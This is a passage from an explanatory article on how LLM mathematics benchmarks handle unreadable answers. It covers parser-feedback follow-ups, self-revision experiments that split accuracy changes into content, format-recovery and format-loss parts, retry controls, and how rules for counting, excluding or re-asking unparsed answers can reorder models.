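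MathArena's message is a better test of restatement because it tells the model not to reason again and lets it answer "None". MathArena also sends the message only when the answer is not in the correct format, so the second reply can't replace a correct answer that the parser has already read. But a model can ignore the instruction. A reasoning model may think before its second reply, notice a mistake and box a corrected answer, and the scorer would give it full marks. If the model has no access to its earlier reasoning and its first message didn't contain the answer, it must either write "None" or work the answer out again.

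The MathArena team doesn't report how often any of this happens either. It publishes the models' outputs, so where these include both replies, someone could compare the answer in the first with the boxed answer in the second. The rate would matter most for models that often need a follow-up, like Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 2% of follow-ups turned a wrong answer into a right one, a model that needed a follow-up on every problem would gain two percentage points, while one that needed it on 1% of problems would gain 0.02.

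## Self-revision experiments: separating changed answers from repaired format

In a self-revision experiment, a model reviews all its answers, including any the scorer couldn't read, without being told whether they were right. Researchers compare accuracy before and after the review, and their results conflict. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, told GPT-4 to find the problems in its GSM8K answers, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 88.4%. When they told it to keep an answer if it was confident and update it otherwise, accuracy rose to 93.4%.

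Measured accuracy can change after a review because the model reasons better or worse, or because its answer becomes readable or unreadable to the parser. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured the two effects separately and found that most of the large gains in their experiments came from answers becoming readable.

### Content, format recovery and format loss

For each problem, Chen and colleagues record whether the extractor could read the first answer and the final one. They call an answer "unparseable" if the extractor finds nothing usable, so their label also covers missing answers. Let y₀ be 1 if the scorer marks the first answer correct and 0 otherwise, and let y_f be the same for the final answer. An unreadable answer always counts as 0. The change in accuracy is then the sum of three parts:

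$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = P(\text{both readable},\, y_0=0,\, y_f=1) - P(\text{both readable},\, y_0=1,\, y_f=0)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{recovery}} = P(\text{only the final answer readable},\, y_f=1)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{loss}} = -P(\text{only the first answer readable},\, y_0=1)$$

Suppose a model answers 100 problems, then reviews its answers, and 26 of them change as follows:

| First answer | Final answer | Problems | Part | Effect on accuracy |
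|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Content | +6 points |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Content | −5 points |
| Unreadable | Right | 12 | Format recovery | +12 points |
| Right | Unreadable | 3 | Format loss | −3 points |

If the model started at 60%, it ends at 70%. Only one of the ten points comes from changes to the answers themselves. The other nine come from format recoveries minus format losses.

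The arithmetic is exact, but describing the twelve recovered answers as "format" recoveries is partly an assumption. In one case, the first response ended with "The speed is 3/4." and no box, and the review added the box. In another, the first response broke off in the middle of a derivative, and the model finished the calculation during the review. Only the first was a format repair, and telling such cases apart requires reading the first responses.

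Chen and colleagues give limits for this uncertainty. If all twelve recovered answers were right from the start and all three lost answers became wrong, the review lowered the model's true accuracy by two points (1 − 3). If the review produced all twelve correct answers and the three lost answers were still right but unreadable, it raised true accuracy by 13 points (1 + 12). These limits aren't strict, because the review may replace a correct answer that the extractor can't read with a readable wrong one. Both responses score zero, so none of the three parts includes this loss.

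Parser feedback is an extreme case because MathConstruct sends it only after a reply that the parser cannot read. All of o3-mini's gain from this feedback therefore counts as format recovery by definition, regardless of how many problems the model solved again.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Chen and colleagues tested four Qwen3.5 models with between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma-4-12B. The tests were GSM8K, problems from Levels 1 to 3 of MATH, and seven sets of coding, multiple-choice and general-knowledge questions. After each first answer, the model received a request to "briefly check" its reasoning without repeating the derivation and then give the final answer. It reviewed its work at most twice and stopped early if the answer didn't change. These are the results in mathematics, in percentage points:

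| Model | Test | Total change | Content | Format recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GSM8K | +1.0 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | GSM8K | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MATH | +8.5 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | MATH | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |

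Format loss was zero in every row. The three larger models changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers on these tests, but in a paper that gave only the totals, the gains of 8 to 10 points on MATH would look like successful self-correction. The 2-billion-parameter model changed 15.5% of its readable GSM8K answers, which lowered its accuracy.

The scorer for MATH compared cleaned strings. Chen and colleagues used SymPy to regrade the answers that were readable both before and after the review, and 28% of them went from wrong to right. The content part stayed the same because the string comparison had missed correct answers equally often both times. Chen and colleagues didn't regrade the recovered answers, so the true format recovery on MATH is probably larger than the table shows.

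Whether the review raised or lowered accuracy also depended on the prompts. An earlier version asked for `#### <answer>`, and models sometimes copied the placeholder. Its review prompt also invited models to redo the full derivation, and they often hit the token limit before reaching an answer. With those prompts, the review lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy by 6.8 points, and format accounted for 6.5 of those points. With a filled-in example, a shorter review and a higher token limit, the review raised accuracy by 1.0 point.

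Chen and colleagues describe the effect of content as small and stable across the two sets of prompts, which fits the 4-billion-parameter model (−0.3 points both times) but not the 2-billion-parameter model. Their figures for the smaller model imply that the effect went from −9.0 to −2.3 points, so the new prompts changed more than readability for that model.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained 8.0 and 9.0 points on GSM8K, and Nemotron gained 15.5 on MATH. The content part of the gain was zero in all three cases. But 22% to 38% of the first answers were unreadable. Chen and colleagues think this happened because these models write at length and run out of tokens. If so, the review let them continue unfinished work, and some of the recovered answers could well be new.

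In some experiments, format explains few of the changes. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, found that self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Answer extraction accounted for only 3.3% of the worsened answers and 3.5% of the improved ones. Most successful corrections fixed errors in formulas, calculations or concepts.

### Fixing the reasoning and asking only for the answer

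Chen and colleagues tested in two ways whether the recovered answers were already present in the first responses. In the first test, they added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to each unreadable first response and let the model write 32 more tokens. That is enough to state an answer, and perhaps to finish a short calculation, but not to solve a problem from the beginning.

On MATH, this short continuation did nearly as well as the full review. The published rates imply the following counts:

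| Model | Unreadable first answers | Right after the continuation | Right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87 | 34 | 41 |

If the two methods mostly succeeded on the same problems, restating the answer explains over 80% of the recovery. This is the best evidence that the MATH gains came largely from repaired format, but it is exploratory because the team ran the test with reconstructed versions of the old prompts and changed its parser after seeing some of the failures.

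On GSM8K, the continuation recovered 63.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's unreadable answers, while the review recovered only 19.2%. Chen and colleagues consider this the clearest result, but it is weaker than it looks because the figures seem to come from the old prompts, which often cut off the review as well. The percentages match 33 and 10 of 52 responses, whereas only about 12 first answers were unreadable with the corrected prompts.

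The second test fixed both the first and the final response and forced a readable answer from each. For GSM8K, the program added "Therefore, the final numerical answer (digits only) is" and blocked every token that wasn't part of a number. For multiple-choice questions, it allowed only the letters of the options. If the original gain came from readability alone, it should shrink to the content part. Chen and colleagues measure this as

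$$\text{closure} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{forced}} - \Delta_{\text{content}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{content}}|},$$

where Δ_forced is the accuracy change with forced answers. A closure of 100% means that the forced result equals the content part.

They report a median closure of 71% over eight combinations of model and test in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. Only six combinations in their table meet that condition. Those six do have a median of 71%, with a range from 55% to 85%, but all of them involve multiple-choice tests. In the two cases of exact closure that the paper highlights, fewer than 8% of first answers were unreadable.

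Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested this way, gained 14.5 points on MMLU without forced answers and 5.3 points with them. The smaller gain is still well above the 0.7 points attributed to changed content. Some of the recovered answers may have been new, or the forced letter may sometimes have been a lucky guess.

This test provides little evidence about mathematics. The GSM8K gains were at most 1.8 points to begin with, and the team left out MATH because its fractions, roots and formulas don't fit a simple list of allowed tokens. The evidence on the large MATH gains comes from the 32-token continuation.

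### Repeating an earlier success

Li and colleagues had reported that models can correct themselves if the prompt takes their confidence into account. After the first answer, the model keeps it if confident and updates it otherwise. If the two answers differ, a further prompt points this out and asks for the best one. Chen and colleagues copied the prompts and the extraction pattern from the released code and ran them on 400 GSM8K problems:

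| Model | First answer | After the confidence prompt | After the decision prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original study | 74.9% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, replication | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, replication | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

The confidence prompt alone raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.2 points, and the decision prompt added another 1.4. The replication mistakenly attributes all 3.6 points to the confidence prompt.

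Neither Qwen model improved. Over the whole procedure, content changes contributed 0.0 points for the smaller model and +0.5 for the larger, so the small overall losses came from format. The protocol asks for the answer between pairs of hash signs, but Qwen also uses two hash signs to mark headings, which interferes with answer extraction.

This doesn't show that the original gain was a format effect. OpenAI withdrew that version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, so nobody can rerun the experiment. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, 3.6 points is about 47 answers. Anyone with the original responses could count how many of those answers were unreadable at first.

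### Four recommended checks

Before anyone claims that a model has corrected itself, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers were readable before and after the review, and splitting the accuracy change into its three parts. Where many answers were unreadable, they also recommend forcing readable answers from the existing responses, as in the second test above. These checks take little extra work for a team that has saved its responses.

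The fourth check applies to systems that accept a revision only when the model had low confidence in its first answer. Researchers should choose the confidence measure in advance and test it on problems they haven't used to set the threshold. The expected gain from such a system is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,T\,r - a\,F\,d,$$

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, T and F are the shares of wrong and right answers that the system sends for revision, r is the share of those wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of those right answers that it damages.

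For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time and revises everything, so T and F are both 1. Repairing 10% of its wrong answers adds two points, but making just 2.5% of its right answers wrong cancels that gain. The "calibration floor" in the paper's title is how well confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones for selective revision to gain at least one point. Several of the 25 combinations of model and test cleared this floor, but in nearly all of those, selective revision could gain almost nothing over revising every answer or none. The one marginal exception was Qwen3.5-9B on general-knowledge questions, where a threshold chosen in advance gained only half a point.

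### Four controls for a second attempt

A second attempt can raise a score because the model restates an answer, gets another try, looks at its work again or writes more. Each cause has its own control:

| Control | What the model receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement with the reasoning fixed | Its first response and a cue for the answer | Answers that were already there |
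| Fresh attempt without feedback | Only the problem | The benefit of another try |
| Contentless "try again" | Its first response and a request with no information about it | The benefit of being asked to look again |
| Equal token budget | The same number of tokens, spent differently | The benefit of writing more |

No published experiment appears to have compared parser feedback with all four controls on mathematics problems. Researchers have used the individual controls with other kinds of second attempt, and some of the effects are large.

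Retrying can help a great deal even without feedback. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models up to 32 independent attempts at arithmetic problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On three-digit addition in base 7, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 8% of the problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32. If each attempt had the same 8% chance of success, three attempts would solve about 22%. But on multiplication in base 7, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

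Studies that don't include a second attempt without feedback as a control can overstate what feedback does. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models reviewed solutions to competition problems and flagged 877 of them as suspect, of which 57.6% were correct. After a second attempt with the suspect steps marked, accuracy was 71.2%, and with detailed comments it was 76.2%, 5.0 points higher. The study acknowledges that it had no condition in which the model simply tried again, so it can't show how much of the 13.6-point gain from 57.6% to 71.2% came from the marks.

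The closest thing to a full set of controls in mathematics is in formal theorem proving, where a program checks each step of a proof. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) gave models repeated attempts at 167 problems and varied what they saw after a failure. A Qwen model solved these numbers of problems:

| What the model saw after a failed proof | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A notice that the attempt had failed | 46 |
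| An instruction to retry | 45 |
| Both the notice and the instruction | 33 |
| Random words and the instruction, five versions | 42 to 49 |
| The failed proof | 23 |
| The failed proof and the checker's error messages | 28 |

Random words did about as well as a true statement that the proof had failed, so small differences between prompts are weak evidence here. Showing the failed proof reduced the number of problems solved by much more than adding the error messages increased it. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, solving 32 problems when told that the proof had failed, 8 when shown the failed proof, and 11 when shown the proof and its error messages.

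*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found something similar in computer programming. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 6 to 7 points higher when they started afresh than when they retried after being shown their failed program with uninformative feedback. Replacing that feedback with real test results made no significant difference.

Parser feedback normally leaves the model's first response in the conversation. The model needs that response to restate its answer. If it has to solve the problem again, a clean start could work better, though these experiments tested proofs and programs rather than final answers.

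### "Wait" and "try again"

A word with no information in it can also change the result. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models recover from errors in mathematical solutions, including errors placed in what appears to be their own work. Adding only the word "Wait" after such an error had these effects on accuracy, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in both conditions:

| Model | Error in its own work | With "Wait" added |
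|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 24.6% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.5% | 77.2% |

Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens changed the first three models' scores by at most about one point in either condition. The models had enough tokens to correct the error without the extra word, but mostly didn't. A second request could help in the same way even if the model ignored its format instructions.

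A "try again" message can reveal that the model's previous answer was wrong. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) improved models' accuracy over several turns by up to 14% by training them with messages such as "Let's try again", which the program sent only after wrong answers. For a true control, the program has to send the same message after both right and wrong answers.

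The wording of a neutral request matters too. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses a baseline second turn that asks the question again. Compared with this baseline, a prompt stressing confidence made a Llama model keep more of its correct answers but fix fewer wrong ones, and a prompt asking for criticism did the opposite.

### The same number of tokens

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared self-revision with a simpler use of the same number of tokens. In the simpler method, the model solves the problem several times independently and a program takes the most common answer. Self-Refine, one of the revision methods, has the model criticise and rewrite its solution three times. Mirzaei tested both with three Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500:

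| Model and test | One solution | Self-Refine | Vote at equal token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine generated about five to six times as much text as a single solution and never scored higher. The vote was ahead in all six comparisons, by 3.6 to 6.3 points. With 150 questions, only three of these differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested, and none remained significant after a stricter correction across the whole study.

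Missing answers also affect this comparison. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and on MATH-500 up to 16% of a method's answers were unreadable, mostly because the solution was cut off. Voting rarely ends without an answer because only some of its solutions have to finish. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every 7-billion-parameter response was readable, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. The excluded questions were longer and harder, so neither figure is clearly right, but some of the vote's advantage probably came from having more chances to finish an answer.

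### When clear feedback doesn't help

Models can also fail to improve when the feedback is nearly ideal. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models up to ten further attempts at each problem they got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. It explained the mistake, and a filter removed the final answer from its message.

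Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the 2024 AIME, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that two Claude 3.7 models still hadn't solved after ten rounds:

| Test | Claude 3.7: failed to use the feedback | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking: failed to use the feedback |
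|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Most of the remaining cases involved poor feedback. Human readers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. The percentages are shares of the problems that stayed unsolved, so they don't measure the chance that a model ignores any one message. AIME has only 30 problems, so its 100% is probably based on fewer than ten unsolved problems per model.

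None of the unsolved AIME problems fell into the category for answers that were essentially right but badly presented, so format was not the obstacle on AIME. But the label "failed to use the feedback" covers both a model that ignored a hint and one that tried to follow it and couldn't do the mathematics.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the detailed feedback with a message that said only "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again." After ten rounds on AIME, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points (eight problems) higher than with the bare message. Llama-3.3 also gained eight problems, and Llama-4-Scout gained ten. Good explanations therefore help, although models fail to use much of the information in them.

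Repeated wrong answers were part of the problem. The team had the two Llama-4 models generate 25 answers in each round and discarded any that had already failed. Accuracy improved but stayed below the target. *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs* (2025) likewise reported better results when a program responded to a wrong answer only by starting a new solution, without telling the model that the answer was wrong.

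Models can also overreact to feedback. In the chemistry experiments of *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model was told that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. It gave up 22% to 32% of its correct answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. MathConstruct's feedback doesn't state that the answer is wrong, but a model could still take a request for a second reply as a hint that it is. The model might then replace a correct answer that only needed to be boxed with a wrong one, which would be scored as a mathematical failure.

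## Which scoring rules make a comparison between models fair

Every benchmark needs a rule for responses whose answer is missing or can't be parsed. An evaluator can count these responses as wrong, exclude them from the score, ask the model to restate its answer, or let it solve the problem again. The choice can determine which of two models scores higher.

### One hundred problems under four rules

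Suppose two models answer the same 100 problems. The grading program marks 60 of Model A's answers right and 25 wrong, and can't read the other 15. It marks 66 of Model B's answers right and 33 wrong, and can't read one. The evaluator then asks both models to restate their unread answers without working on the problems any further. Of A's 15 unread answers, 12 turn out to be right, and B's one unread answer turns out to be wrong.

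| Rule for unread answers | Model A | Model B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 60/100 = 60% | 66/100 = 66% | B, by 6 points |
| Exclude | 60/85 = 70.6% | 66/99 = 66.7% | A, by 3.9 points |
| Allow a restatement | 72/100 = 72% | 66/100 = 66% | A, by 6 points |
| Allow re-solving | at most 75% | 66% or 67% | probably A |

With re-solving, A gets 15 new attempts. If it keeps its 12 right answers, it ends between 72% and 75%, but it could also replace some of them with wrong ones. B gets only one new attempt, although it has 33 wrong answers that it might have corrected with another try. MathConstruct argues for feedback on the grounds that evaluators otherwise underestimate models. That justifies crediting A's 12 lost answers, but it is a weaker reason to credit new solutions to the other three problems.

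If nobody examines the unread answers, the evaluator can still give limits. With r right answers and u unread ones among n problems, and no mistakes in the answers that the program did read,

$$\frac{r}{n} \le \text{accuracy} \le \frac{r+u}{n}.$$

A's accuracy is therefore between 60% and 75%, and B's is between 66% and 67%. A is ahead if at least 8 of its 15 unread answers are right, and B is ahead if 5 or fewer are. Without more information, the evaluator can't rank the two models.

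The score with exclusions is always somewhere between these limits, because excluding unread answers is the same as assuming that the model got them right as often as the others:

$$\frac{r}{n-u} = \frac{1}{n}\left(r + u \cdot \frac{r}{n-u}\right).$$

Excluding the 15 unread answers in effect credits A with 10.6 of them. Since 12 were correct, exclusion slightly understates A's accuracy. It would greatly overstate A's accuracy if most of the 15 were unfinished attempts at hard problems.

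Some studies outside mathematics report results under more than one scoring rule. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, excludes invalid outputs but also gives the result with them counted as failures, because they "may not be missing at random". This check is useful but covers only part of the possible range, since A scores 70.6% with exclusions and its upper limit is 75%.

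Keeping unread responses in the denominator lowers a model's accuracy, but it also lowers the error rate if those responses don't count as errors. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models know which cultural norms are universal, calculates error rates this way. If a mathematics benchmark did the same, A would have an error rate of 25% and B one of 33%. A would look better than B, even though its first-attempt accuracy on the same responses, 60%, is lower than B's.

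### Excluding failures as "genuine model issues"

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks such as sorting a list, adding numbers and finding a median. The prompt called for a boxed answer. If the extractor found no box, it searched for phrases such as "the answer is", then checked code blocks, then the last lines of the response.

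The researchers checked 500 responses by hand and reported that extraction worked for 98.7%. They traced 47% of the failures to responses with several contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% to broken output such as one character repeated endlessly. They called these failures "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations" and took this as support for excluding the responses from the accuracy calculation.

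The argument supports counting these failures as wrong instead of excluding them. Exclusion would be easier to defend if the extractor had been at fault, since a model shouldn't lose points for an extractor bug. But a model that repeats one character until it runs out of tokens has failed to answer the question, and leaving out that failure overstates how often it answers correctly. Buried answers are different because a patient reader could find them, so asking the model to restate them would be better than excluding them or counting them as wrong.

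An exclusion rate of 1.3% can raise a score by at most 1.3 points, which would hardly matter if it were the same for every model. But the rate may be higher, since the extractor's four steps have success rates between 72.1% and 94.2%, which average about 92% when weighted by the share of responses each step handled.

The rate probably also varies a lot between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.2% for accuracy in the main results and 63.5% for instruction following, one of the lowest instruction-following scores in the study. In a separate experiment on reasoning length, its accuracy was 92% with extended reasoning turned off. Different settings may explain part of the 37-point gap, but the low instruction-following score suggests that formatting also contributed.

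If so, exclusion can't have worked as described, because it would have kept most format failures from lowering the model's accuracy. The paper's pseudocode adds every response to the total, even when the extractor finds no answer, so those responses count as wrong. Srivastava and colleagues released their code, so someone could check which rule produced the published scores.

### How exclusion rewards failure on hard problems

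Suppose a test has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones. Models C and D each solve 70 of the easy problems and give readable wrong answers to the other ten. C also answers all the hard problems and gets four right, while D runs out of tokens on every hard problem before answering. If missing answers count as wrong, C scores 74% and D scores 70%. If the evaluator excludes them, C still scores 74%, but D scores 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and leads by 13.5 points because the hard problems it didn't finish no longer count.

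More generally, leaving out a group of responses raises this score whenever the model would have been right less often on them than on the rest. This is usually true of unfinished solutions, as it was in Mirzaei's experiments on self-revision. In the extreme case, a model that answers only one problem and gets it right scores 100%.

Evaluators who exclude responses should therefore at least publish each model's exclusion rate. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models assign responsibility and blame, excludes 1.51% of outputs overall and lists the share of valid outputs for each model, task and prompt. It also warns against judging a model by its score alone if the model seldom gives a readable answer.

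A request that fails for technical reasons needs a separate rule, since the model may never have had a chance to respond. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a multiple-choice study, counts a completed response with no readable option as incorrect in its accuracy scores but tracks incomplete requests separately. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, MathArena repeats failed requests until they succeed. If a model's requests fail too often, the team leaves the model out until its connection is more stable, because repeated retries can raise or lower performance.

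Repeating failed requests is safer than dropping them. If MathArena had dropped the difficult problems on which GLM's requests timed out, a fault in GLM's own service would have raised its score.

### Should a mathematics score depend on notation?

One view is that answer format shouldn't affect a model's math score, because the value 3/4 is equally correct in a box, after four hash signs or in a sentence.

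The choice of format can favour particular models too. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) asked models to judge claims and answer with either short codes or written labels. With codes, a Qwen model gave invalid responses in 0.02% of cases on the FEVER dataset, and a Llama model in 6.52%. Neither format was consistently better for Llama. Changing from codes to labels raised its invalid-response rate from 2.4% to 14.9% on scientific claims but lowered it from 14.0% to 8.2% on the FEVEROUS dataset.

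The opposing view is that following a stated format is part of the task. If a program uses a model's answer in the next step of a calculation, "The speed is 3/4" may be useless or may make the program fail. The prompt also stated the rule. The staff of the Open LLM Leaderboard made a similar argument when they defended penalising models that didn't copy the format of the examples.

This second argument is right about software, but it only justifies testing the format that the software needs. A model that never uses LaTeX boxes may still fill in a form correctly, and an engineer can often add a second request or a more tolerant parser. Failing a benchmark's format is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail in a particular product. A strict first-attempt score in the program's own format is the right measure for someone connecting a model to a program they can't change. Someone who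 wants to know which model is better at mathematics should use the score after restatement.

The underlying issue is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that 21.1% required structured output formats, which can be difficult for models in themselves. The paper recommends testing formatting skill on its own, allowing retries to help separate it from the skill of interest, and checking that the extractor is accurate and unbiased.

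These recommendations fit the evidence from mathematics better than the review's own worked example does. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K's answer format simple, and it is for a person, but strict and flexible scores for the same responses can differ by tens of points. The review's advice about retries also doesn't distinguish between restating an answer and solving the problem again.

A common check on construct validity is whether tests of the same ability agree, which is called convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of mathematics, where scores on MATH, AIME and other benchmarks should rise and fall together. A set of tests also needs discriminant validity, meaning its scores should be distinguishable from measures of other abilities.

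Agreement between mathematics benchmarks could be misleading. If they all require a boxed answer, a model that doesn't box its answers will do badly on every one, and the benchmarks will agree partly because they share the same fault. To detect this, researchers need to compare the mathematics scores with a separate measure of how well each model follows instructions.

### Scoring mathematics and instruction-following separately

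*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to AIME. Each problem comes with one, two or three additional instructions that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas, writing exactly three bullet points, or finishing with a set phrase. One score counts the responses that obey every instruction, and another counts correct final answers whether or not the response obeys the instructions.

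The researchers tested 23 reasoning models, including these four:

| Model | Obeyed every instruction | Correct without the instructions | Correct with the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen3-14B followed instructions best of the 23 models, but it still broke at least one on almost half the problems. When the prompts included instructions, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than Qwen3-14B but followed the instructions far less often.

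A scorer that gave credit only for correct answers in obedient responses would almost certainly reverse the order of Open-Reasoner-Zero and Qwen3-14B. Open-Reasoner-Zero could score at most 15.5%. Qwen3-14B would score about 33% if correctness and obedience were unrelated, and at least 15.0% in any case, because its rates for the two, 64.3% and 50.7%, add up to 115%. A reader who saw only the combined score couldn't tell that Open-Reasoner-Zero had solved more problems.

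Adding the instructions lowered correctness for 21 of the 23 models. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, which it may be. But they required the final answer to match the reference exactly, and instructions to avoid commas or to wrap the whole response in quotation marks could interfere with extraction. Some of the lost points may therefore be correct answers that the checker missed. Rescoring the responses with a more tolerant checker would help settle this.

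They also point out that, for four of the models, responses that were both correct and obedient were rarer than responses that were only one of the two. This is weaker evidence for a trade-off, because the same pattern can appear when correctness and obedience are unrelated. One of the four, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was correct 36.4% of the time and obedient 22.1% of the time. If the two were independent, about 8% of its responses would be both, 28% only correct and 14% only obedient.

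A better reason for caution about strict format instructions is that repeating them can lower a model's mathematics score. In another experiment, researchers repeated the instructions at the end of each model's reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed them 59.3% of the time instead of 43.8%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A follow-up request like MathArena's avoids this problem.

MathIF's instructions are harder than "put your answer in a box", so a model's MathIF score doesn't measure how often it will fail at a simple format. The model's responses on the benchmark itself are better evidence of that. Srivastava and colleagues list an instruction-following score next to each model's accuracy, and the model with the higher score on one can have the lower score on the other. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scores 96.6% on instruction-following and 35.8% on accuracy, while its Phi-4-reasoning-plus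 scores 88.9% and 69.5%.

### Equal limits on tool calls

A comparison can be invalid even when the same rule applies to every model. One of MathArena's benchmarks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. In September 2025, the team limited models to 20 tool calls (requests to run a program) per problem, which was more than enough for the models of the time.

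A few months later, a user suspected that the limit was holding back some newer open models. The team found that these models often came close to 20 calls. When it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 25% to 50%. Closed models gained less because they had followed the instruction about the limit more closely.

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes the original test as fair, because all models had the same resources, but says it had a problem with construct validity. The team wanted to know whether a model could solve the problems, but the test measured whether it could solve them within 20 calls. The format rules discussed above have the same weakness. Requiring every model to box its answer treats them all equally, but it would have penalised Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than most other models.

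A limit of 200 calls is also a choice, and the 25% figure would be more useful to someone who can make only 20. Evaluators can measure ability by raising the limit until scores stop changing. If they instead want to measure performance within a given limit, they should state that limit in the benchmark's description.

Limits on response length can distort a comparison in the same way. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9%, averaging 379 tokens per response, and Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2%, averaging 6,066. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning fell to 53.5%. Only models that write long solutions would lose many answers to such a limit, even when it applies to every model.

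A bug in a tool that every model uses can still affect only one of them. MathArena's tool for running C++ programs always reported a running time close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro responded as if its programs were being stopped after less than a second, and began running its C++ code through the Python tool, which reported the time correctly.

Since August 2026, MathArena has run each model inside the coding program that its developer recommends, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's, with no internet access. This is closer to how people use the models, but the test conditions are no longer identical, and differences between the programs could affect the scores. The team compared programs for two models and found a negligible effect, which is reassuring but limited evidence about the other models.

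### What a report should state

No single score can serve both a reader interested in mathematics and one interested in format. A report can serve both by publishing the parts from which the scores come. For models A and B, it could look like this, with invented figures for the types of unread answer and the extra tokens:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt score, unread answers counted as wrong | 60% | 66% |
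| Score after restatement | 72% | 66% |
| Wrong answers on the first attempt | 25 | 33 |
| Unparseable answers on the first attempt | 12 | 1 |
| Missing answers on the first attempt | 3 | 0 |
| Second requests sent | 15 | 1 |
| Extra tokens written | 900 | 60 |

With the counts, readers can apply whichever rule they prefer, calculate the score with exclusions and the limits for unexamined answers, and see that A's problem is mostly formatting. If a model wrongly rejects the premise of some problems, the report should count those responses separately.

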